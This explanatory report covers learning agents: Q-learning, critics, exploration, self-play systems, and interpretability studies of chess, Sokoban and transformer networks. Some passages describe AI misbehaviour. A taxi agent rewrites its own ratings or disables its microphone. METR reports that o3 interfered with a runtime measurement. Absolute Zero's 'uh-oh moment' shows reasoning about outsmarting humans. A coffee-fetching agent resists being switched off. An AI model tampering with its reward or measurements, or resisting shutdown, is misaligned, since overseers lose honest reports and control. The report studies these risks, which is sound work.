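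The program searched a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of the position's features. It learned the weights by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during the game. It also stored positions that came up often, which let it search deeper when they came up again.

The program compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, then adjusted its weights to bring the two closer together. Giving every position the same score would make them agree perfectly, but the scores would be useless. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces. The fixed weight served as a crude performance standard, though not a fully reliable one.

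In his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters. One change was to score groups of related features together instead of adding up each feature separately.

### Where the four parts came from

Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1977), in *A Model for Learning Systems*, described a learning system with six components and proposed stacking such systems in layers, each working at a different level of abstraction. Buchanan and colleagues (1978) gave a longer account in *Models of Learning Systems*, an encyclopedia article that Russell and Norvig cite as a source of their design. The article's performance element, critic and learning element do much the same jobs as those in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The fourth component, an "instance selector", picks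 the examples that the system learns from. The remaining two are a shared store of information and a "world model", which consists of the designer's fixed assumptions about the task and so differs from what this report calls a world model.

Their critic always evaluates, but it may also locate the cause of an error and recommend a repair. In a poker program by Donald Waterman, the critic identified the rules responsible for a poor bet and suggested the bet the program should have made. The critic in Russell and Norvig's textbook only evaluates, which leaves credit assignment to the learning element.

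The instance selector resembles the problem generator, but it does not have to be part of the agent. One version of Samuel's program learned from moves in books, so people had chosen its examples. By contrast, a tic-tac-toe program by Robin Popplestone formed competing hypotheses about what makes a winning position and generated examples to decide between them. Buchanan and colleagues consider a selector sophisticated only if it responds to what the performance element can and cannot yet do.

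### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a small enough algorithm to show all four parts at work. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. After each action, the agent updates one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

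Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the agent shifts its estimate towards the new one.

Suppose a taxi drives from the station to a bridge and then to the airport, where it earns a reward of 10. It earns nothing on the way. All its estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

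| After trip | Q(station, take the bridge road) | Q(bridge, drive on to the airport) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

On the first trip, the taxi learns nothing about the bridge road, because its estimate for the next stage is still 0. On the second trip, that estimate is 5, so the value of the bridge road moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5. The values of the bridge road and the next stage eventually approach 9 and 10. Q-learning thus assigns credit for a reward one decision further back on each trip.

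The performance element looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest number. The update rule is the learning element. Michael Hahsler's course slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, match the reward to the critic and the exploration of new actions to the problem generator.

Setting the learning rate is one case of a choice that Buchanan and colleagues had described for learning elements in general, which is how much to change after each lesson. A system that adopts each lesson in full learns quickly when its information is perfect, but one wrong lesson can mislead it badly. Smaller changes are safer but require more examples.

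### Values without a model

In *Learning to Act*, Poole and Mackworth describe Q-learning as learning the best policy from a history of states, actions and rewards. The agent does not need the probability that an action will lead to a particular state. The taxi's table contains a value for taking the bridge road from the station, but does not record where that road leads.

In Russell and Norvig's series, the world model comes in with the second design, and the goal-based and utility-based agents both use it to make predictions. A Q-learning agent does not fit this order, because it ranks its actions by expected reward, as a utility-based agent does, but has no model. The fourth edition adds a remark, absent from the same passage in the third, that "not all utility-based agents are model-based". It explains that a model-free agent can learn which action is best in a situation without ever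 learning exactly how that action changes the environment. The diagram of a utility-based agent still includes a model in both editions.

Q-learning could also go at the other end of the series, near simple reflex agents, because a finished table of Q-values maps the latest state to an action without predicting anything. Poole and Mackworth's ten dimensions suit Q-learning better. Their labels for it include "utility", "learning" and "fully observable", none of which implies that the agent has a model.

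Without a model, the taxi adapts slowly. Suppose its estimates have settled at 9 for the station and 10 for the bridge, and the tunnel road from the station has a value of 6. The bridge then closes, so trips that way earn no reward. The first wasted trip lowers the bridge's estimate from 10 to 5 but leaves the station's unchanged. The second lowers the station's estimate from 9 to 6.75, which is still better than the tunnel. The third lowers it to 4.5, so the taxi switches to the tunnel. A planner would have deleted the bridge from its map after one wasted trip, or after none if it had heard about the closure on the radio.

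Like a reflex taxi's rules, the Q-values work for only one destination, so a taxi that has learned the way to the airport needs a new set for the railway station.

In *Model-Based Methods*, Poole and Mackworth note another disadvantage of Q-learning. It makes only one update per action, although a physical robot may have many seconds to compute between actions. An agent could instead use its experience to estimate a model of the probabilities and rewards, then use the spare time to update many values from it. After one successful trip to the airport, a taxi that did this could calculate the values 9 and 10 directly, if it assumed that the roads would always behave as they did on that trip. Model-free learning makes more sense when experience is easy to gather, as in a simulator, or when the world is very hard to model.

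### The critic in actor–critic methods

Reinforcement learning also uses the word "critic" in a different sense. In an actor–critic method, the actor is a policy that chooses actions, and the critic is a learned estimate V(s) of the reward that will follow from state s. After each action, the program calculates r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the result is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the program makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

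Suppose V is 6 at the station and 8 at the bridge. Taking the bridge road gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2, so the actor will take it more often. If the critic had wrongly valued the bridge at 3, the result would have been −3.3, and the actor would have taken a good road less often. Further trips over the bridge would correct the estimate.

The textbook's critic applies a standard that must stay fixed, whereas this critic changes constantly and can be wrong. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, this critic belongs in the learning element, and the textbook's critic supplies the reward r.

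### Why an agent has to explore

Suppose a taxi can take route 1, which pays 5, or route 2, which pays 10. The taxi's estimates for both routes start at 0, and α is 1, so one trip is enough to learn what a route pays. If it tries route 1 first, that estimate rises to 5 while the other stays at 0, so the taxi takes route 1 forever. Its estimate for route 2 is wrong, and no trip on route 1 will reveal the error.

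The simplest problem generator makes the taxi choose at random on 10% of its trips. Half of those trips go by route 2, so the chance of trying it is 0.05 on each trip, and the taxi finds the better route after 1 / 0.05 = 20 trips on average. About one taxi in twenty will still not have found it after 60 trips. Once it has found route 2, the taxi takes it on 95% of its trips and earns an average of 9.75 per trip. Over 1,000 trips, it earns about 9,650 on average, compared with 5,000 if it never explores.

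Finding route 2 once is not always enough. If α is 0.1, the first trip raises the route's estimate only from 0 to 1, and the taxi has to try the route seven times before the estimate passes 5. At one try every 20 trips, this takes about 140 trips.

A designer can also make the taxi optimistic by starting both estimates at 20. With α at 1, the first trip on route 1 lowers that route's estimate to 5, so the taxi tries route 2 next, gets a reward of 10, and stays there. It finds the better route on its second trip without any random choices. But if roadworks later raise the reward on route 1 to 15, the optimistic taxi will never discover the change, whereas the taxi that explores at random still takes route 1 on 5% of its trips. A Q-learning agent has to keep trying every action in every state to be sure of learning the best policy.

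Random exploration is a crude method, and it could lead a vehicle to test its brakes near a school. The textbook's problem generator instead suggests experiments where the agent's knowledge is poor. Russell and Norvig compare it to Galileo, who dropped rocks from a tower only to improve his theory of motion.

### Keeping the standard out of reach

Russell and Norvig insist that the performance standard be fixed, and suggest thinking of it as outside the agent, because the agent must not alter it to fit its own behaviour. The Q-learning update illustrates the risk. Suppose passengers rate each trip from 1 to 5 on a screen, the taxi's reward is the rating, and careful driving earns an average of 4. If the taxi's computer can also write to the file that holds the ratings, one of its possible actions is to write a 5. It will eventually try this while exploring, and the update will rank it above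 careful driving, because the formula doesn't take into account where the reward came from. An agent that explores and learns faster will learn to alter its ratings sooner.

Even if an agent cannot change its performance standard, it may still be able to tamper with the measurements that feed it. A taxi that switched off its microphone would never hear other drivers swear, so its record would look perfect under the original standard. The designer therefore has to keep both the sensors and the scoring program out of the agent's reach. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to pick it up again is a different case, because it exploits a badly chosen measure without altering its standard or its sensors.

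Language models have done this in tests. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had sometimes interfered with how the test measured running time, so that the program appeared faster than it was. Using such scores as rewards in training would reinforce the trick.

An agent can still learn about the standard without altering it. When the taxi that sounds its horn revises its utility function, it changes only its estimate of how much people dislike noise. The fourth edition recommends that an agent's design reflect uncertainty about the true objective when the performance measure is hard to specify. Someone outside the agent still has to decide what counts as evidence. Buchanan and colleagues cite a similar observation by Yakov Tsypkin, who called learning without a teacher something of an illusion because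 the designer defines the standards at the start, even if nobody is present later.

### Reflexion and Voyager

Some programs built on language models have recognisable versions of the four parts. In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, a language model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a short note on what went wrong, and reads its notes before trying again. The feedback comes from the critic, which is a set of tests when the task is programming. The step that writes the notes is the learning element. Reflexion has no problem generator, because people supply the tasks.

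The model writes the programming tests itself, so the standard is not really outside the agent. On 50 difficult Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. With the notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, so reflecting without a critic made it worse. On a set of Python problems, Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4, probably because many wrong programs passed the tests the model had written.

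Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023), used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Its problem generator proposed the next task based on what the player had and could already do. GPT-4 then wrote a program to carry out the task. A separate call to GPT-4 acted as the critic and judged whether the program had succeeded, and Voyager stored successful programs as skills for later use. Replacing the proposed tasks with a random sequence reduced the number of different items Voyager found by 93%, and removing the critic reduced it by 73%.

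Neither system changed the language model itself, so everything they learned was in stored text and code. Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews agent mechanisms and gives its highest grade only if experience changes how an agent makes later choices. Storing text alone does not qualify.

### Absolute Zero

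In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on tasks it had set itself. The same model acts as both a proposer, which invents small programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The critic is a Python interpreter, which runs each proposed program to find the correct answer and then checks the solver's answer against it.

Every task involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that reverses a list and drops the first item, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 1. The solver may have to do any of the following:

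- **Deduction.** It gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** It gets the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. Python accepts any that works, such as 1, 2, 9.
- **Induction.** It gets a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that also handles the hidden half.

The hidden examples make the test harder to game, because a program that just lists the answers it has seen will fail on them. Python also rejects any proposed program that uses certain sensitive packages or gives different outputs when run twice.

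The proposer is the problem generator, and it learns too. The solver attempts each task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposer's reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. The proposer is therefore an instance selector that responds to the performance element's current abilities, as Buchanan and colleagues wanted. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

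The formula measures difficulty, but a difficult task may offer nothing to learn. A program could scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the output will be "yes" or "no". The solver would be right about half the time and learn nothing, yet the proposer would keep earning about 0.5.

Absolute Zero also illustrates the two meanings of "critic". Python supplies the reward, as the critic does in a learning agent, but the system has no critic of the actor–critic kind. It judges whether a reward is better than usual by subtracting the average reward for the same role and type of task, so it tracks six averages.

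The best medium-sized model, with 7 billion parameters, started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programming tasks. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, averaged 48.6. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since Qwen2.5 had already learned from much human writing. Larger models improved more, with gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

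Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out how much each contributed, using the general version of Qwen2.5.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer does not see earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer invents tasks but does not learn | 45.4 |
| Full system | 46.8 |

Training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Showing it earlier tasks and telling it to produce something different added 3 points. In this system, variety mattered more than learning which tasks were the right difficulty.

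The average scores do not show whether the model acquired new abilities. Each score is based on one answer per question, so it would also rise if training only made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines this question using versions of the system with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The standard that Python provides applies only to the system's answers. During training with a different base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, the system produced a passage of reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A critic that only compares outputs cannot penalise such a passage if the answer that follows is correct.

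More recent agents combine training with stored skills. Fan and Lan give their highest grade to one of these, SCALAR, in which symbolic knowledge and a learned policy update each other. They note that it still cannot transfer what it learns between domains and has no reliable way to fall back on explicit planning.

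## Looking for the same components inside trained networks

Each design so far has parts that someone wrote, such as a list of rules, a map or a goal test. A trained neural network consists of millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good enough, and nobody labels what they do. Some of these weights may still do the job of a map or a search.

Researchers look for these components by testing how a network behaves and recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a box will move. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that fact, so stronger studies also alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

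### Chess moves without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, an engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per estimate. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, a short program uses the network to rate every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

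| Player | Searches when playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It cannot have memorised the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. But it did not match Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate, and Leela also played much better with search than without it.

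The transformer's inputs and outputs are close to those of a simple reflex agent. It receives the current position with almost no history, so it may repeat an earlier position without recognizing it. This weakness is typical of reflex agents, and in chess it can turn a winning game into a draw, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround for this problem.

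*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a similar network on boards unlike any in its training data, which excluded, for example, every position with three white queens. The network still made legal moves on 97.2% of boards with extra pieces and 90.2% of boards with up to 15 white knights. Its strategy transferred less well. In tournaments against five weakened versions of a search-based chess engine, it came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. A search-based engine can apply the same procedure to any starting position and needs only a new goal test for Horde.

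### Look-ahead inside the network

These networks play without a search program, but they could do something like a search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela's network, with its usual search switched off, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. The solutions are at least three moves long, counting each player's moves separately, so the third move is the solver's second.

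The main test was activation patching. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, perhaps with one piece removed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network looks ahead, changing the activations for the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of first move.

Patching that square in the tenth layer lowered the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, apart from the one the researchers had altered and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the best third move with 92% accuracy.

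The result applies to difficult puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of several lines considered at once, but both varied greatly with the position.

The network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final move-choosing stage to the activations in each earlier layer to see what it would have played at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while the solutions often began by sacrificing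 a piece. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which a queen move gives immediate checkmate. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The paper traces this error to activations that gave too much weight to a defensive concern about a pawn. A goal-based program that searched just one move ahead would choose the queen move because it passes the goal test, whereas look-ahead is only one influence on the trained network's choice.

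### Belief states in transformers

The chess networks receive nearly all the information they need in the current position. A transformer that predicts sequences has to infer the present situation from what came before. It can attend to the whole sequence at every step, so there is no obvious reason for it to condense the sequence into a belief state.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from small artificial processes with hidden states, and found that the transformers represent belief states. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to the Bayesian update, and for one of their processes the points for all possible sequences form a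 fractal.

Nobody gave the network this picture or the hidden states. Shai and colleagues then looked for weighted sums of its activations that would give the coordinates of the right point in the triangle. Plotting these sums for many sequences produced a close copy of the fractal.

A network could predict the next symbol well with less information than a belief state contains. Suppose a process produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit doesn't depend on the first, so a predictor that discarded the first bit would predict the second just as well, but it would be unable to predict the third. A belief state distinguishes between such histories even when they give the same prediction for the next symbol.

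Later work examined how transformers compute and store these beliefs. The textbook update handles one percept at a time, starting from the previous result, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a restricted form of updating that fits this architecture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) deals with processes made of several parts. Five independent parts with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a full belief state needs 242 numbers, while keeping a separate belief for each part takes ten in total.

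*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that react to each other's outputs. Transformers that learned to predict the exchange developed a separate representation of each process's hidden state. If the beliefs about the two hidden states start out independent, they provably stay independent, because the transformer sees everything that passes between the processes. In Boyen and Koller's freeway network, by contrast, hidden variables affected one another directly and became correlated.

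This method works only if the researcher can calculate the correct beliefs and check for them in the activations. That is possible for a process with three hidden states, but nobody can write down the correct belief state for all of a language model's training text.

### The world-model theorem

An agent that plans needs a world model as well as a belief state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, under certain conditions, anyone who can observe an agent's choices can recover a world model from them. The proof makes these assumptions:

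- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and does not choose at random.
- It accepts goals made up of subgoals to achieve in order, as a goal-conditioned policy might, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
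- For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The number δ is its failure rate.

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. This requirement involves no assumptions about how the agent works or learned.

Suppose a taxi succeeds with probability 0.7 whenever it tries to join a busy road. An investigator who does not know this number can give the taxi goals and observe its first turn. One such goal is to do either of the following:

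- Turn left now, then make ten attempts to join the road, of which at most r succeed.
- Turn right now, then make ten attempts, of which more than r succeed.

The taxi cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so its first turn amounts to a bet.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
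| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect taxi switches from right to left at r = 7. The investigator can infer from this that the probability of joining the road is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide. Doing the same for every state, action and result gives a complete transition model.

The switching point is less certain if the taxi is imperfect. With δ = 0.4, the taxi may choose the worse bet if that bet's chance of success is at least 0.6 times the better one's. At r = 7 the ratio is 0.38 / 0.62, or about 0.62, so the taxi could still turn right and not switch until r = 8.

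Richens and colleagues prove that, if P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for P = 0.7. Each attempt takes two subgoals and the first turn adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
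| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit on the model's error at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. If a goal must be met on the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to meet it, but not how likely. It would choose the same action whether two actions had success chances of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of these probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at such goals.

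They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### What it means to contain a model

The theorem concerns the information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. An investigator could recover a world model from the table's entries, although the table never predicts anything.

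*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes also notes that the goals in the proof require little of an agent that sees only part of its environment. After its first action, it can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has completed all the attempts, so the only hard part is choosing the better bet. The result might not hold if slow solutions were penalized, and it does not hold in general if the goals refer to what the agent perceives instead of the true state.

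The requirement to do well at every goal is also very strong. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals are deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time, which allows an agent to model some parts of the world accurately and others poorly. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of a known environment but cannot discover an unknown one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) instead requires only good average performance on certain families of prediction tasks, and proves that this forces an agent to have an internal state that supports prediction.

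### Good directions from an incoherent map

Success at one task is much weaker evidence. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied networks that had learned to give directions for taxi rides. The directions were good, but the street map they implied was incoherent, and the networks did badly when rides included detours.

The tests compare sequences of moves. If two routes end at the same junction, the network should allow the same directions afterwards, and if they end at different junctions, it should treat them differently. A network can fail these tests and still handle most ordinary rides, because those rides rarely expose its inconsistencies. The tests apply only to worlds with a finite set of states and exact rules, such as a street grid or a board game.

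This does not contradict the world-model theorem, because a network trained on ordinary rides may not meet the theorem's conditions. An agent would reveal an accurate map if it could reach any destination by any sequence of stops with nearly the best possible chance of success.

Probe results are not conclusive either. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an unsound model look sound. A probe might find the taxi's current junction in the activations even if the network is wrong about which streets leave that junction.

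*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes training a network further on small sets of new data and examining how it generalises. If the network has learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits, it should tend to fit new data with functions that obey those mechanics. This tests whether the network can apply the model to a new task, much as a detour tests the taxi.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

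In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push each box onto a target in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned to play very well by model-free reinforcement learning. It has no search program, but it runs its layers several times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether such an agent plans. Because the usual definitions of planning require an explicit world model, they used a looser one, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

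They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction in which a box would next leave the square, if one ever did, and the direction from which the player would next arrive. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes changed as the network computed. In one example, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the readings predicted its later actions better.

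They then tried to change the plans. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives success rates across the network's three layers, with random patterns for comparison.

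| Route they tried to change | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes found. The evidence that the agent evaluates those routes is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples of routes changing. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

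Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a given direction. Wiping the long-term memory of these 59 channels lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while wiping that of the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain most of the difference.

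The weights that connect these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar parts in four other separately trained networks. They also used their account to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After they made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, it solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board.

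Since this agent predicts some of the consequences of its actions, "model-free" describes its training better than it describes the trained network.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utilities by asking language models what they prefer. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these descriptions and told them to choose the one they preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

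Models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of preferring x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ turns a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

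Larger models had more consistent preferences. One measure was how often their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, breaking transitivity. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose between each pair at random.

A model's answers may depend on the prompt. For example, a model that tends to pick whichever option comes first would appear to have preferences it lacks. Mazeika and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model picks "A" 90% of the time whatever the options are, each outcome averages out to 50%, which looks like indifference.

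Swapping the order of the outcomes does not remove every effect of wording. An average of 70% could come from a mild preference that holds under every wording, or from a strong one that reverses when the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, which makes the second explanation less likely for those models. A model also cannot answer that neither outcome is better, so the format can hide gaps in its preferences.

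The answers are also only stated preferences, and a model that says it would rather have the parrot may do nothing to get one when it acts as an agent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models also represent utilities internally and use them to make choices. To show this, researchers would have to find the utilities in a model's activations, change them, and see its actions change to match. Finding them would not be enough, just as finding Sokoban routes was not enough to show that the agent followed them.

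### What training and behaviour reveal

Internal state is the easiest component to detect from an agent's behavior. If a deterministic agent responds differently to the same percept after different histories, it must have kept some information about those histories. A network's architecture can also show that it has no internal state. For example, a chess network that receives only the current position cannot carry over information from earlier ones.

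Detecting a world model takes many more tests. Good performance on a wide range of multi-step goals, not just on familiar journeys, shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a model.

Behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent plans, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same behaviour. Storage limits can make such a table implausible, and improvement with extra thinking time is a useful clue that the agent plans. The Sokoban studies provide stronger evidence because changing the plan inside the network led the agent to follow the new one. Behaviour alone also cannot show that an agent stores a utility function, however consistent its choices are.

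A network's training method alone does not show whether the network learned to search. Ruoss and colleagues' network was trained on estimates from an engine that searches, but it could have learned to predict those estimates without searching itself. The Sokoban agent developed something like search even though it had none to copy.

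## Which designs count as goal-directed

Two tic-tac-toe programs can play identically but choose their moves in different ways. One uses the minimax method. It reads the rules and the current board, then works through every possible continuation to find its best move, assuming that the opponent also plays as well as possible. The other looks up the board in a table of about 5,500 entries, which gives the move that minimax would choose in each position. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) notes that only the minimax player seems to be trying to win.

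Shah, an AI safety researcher, then supposes the rules change so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. Given the new rule, the minimax player still plays perfectly. The table player starts losing, because its table still has it complete any line with two crosses and a free square.

On a structural view, a system is goal-directed if it represents a goal and uses it to select actions. On a behavioural view, it is goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps an observer predict what it will do. The two views can differ on the simplest agents. Alan Bundy described a simple reflex agent's goals as compiled into its rules. Such an agent has no goals on the structural view, because nothing in the program represents them, but it may have some on the behavioural view.

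Whether a design counts as goal-directed matters in AI safety because people use goals to predict what an AI system will do in untested situations. One common worry is that an agent with a goal such as fetching coffee will prevent people from turning it off, since it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. That prediction assumes the agent will do whatever best achieves its goal, even in a new situation.

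### Goals in the program

Under the structural view, the goal-based and utility-based agents in Russell and Norvig's list are goal-directed because they choose actions using a stored goal or utility function. Simple reflex and model-based reflex agents follow rules, so they don't count as goal-directed.

Shah argues that searching for the best action is neither sufficient nor necessary for being goal-directed. His counterexample to sufficiency is an agent that searches its available actions for one whose name begins with the letter "A". It selects actions by a criterion but is not aiming at anything in the world. A commenter on his essay suggested ruling out criteria that depend on how the program represents its actions. If a programmer renamed "accelerate" as "speed up", Shah's agent would behave differently in the same traffic, whereas a taxi heading for the airport would not.

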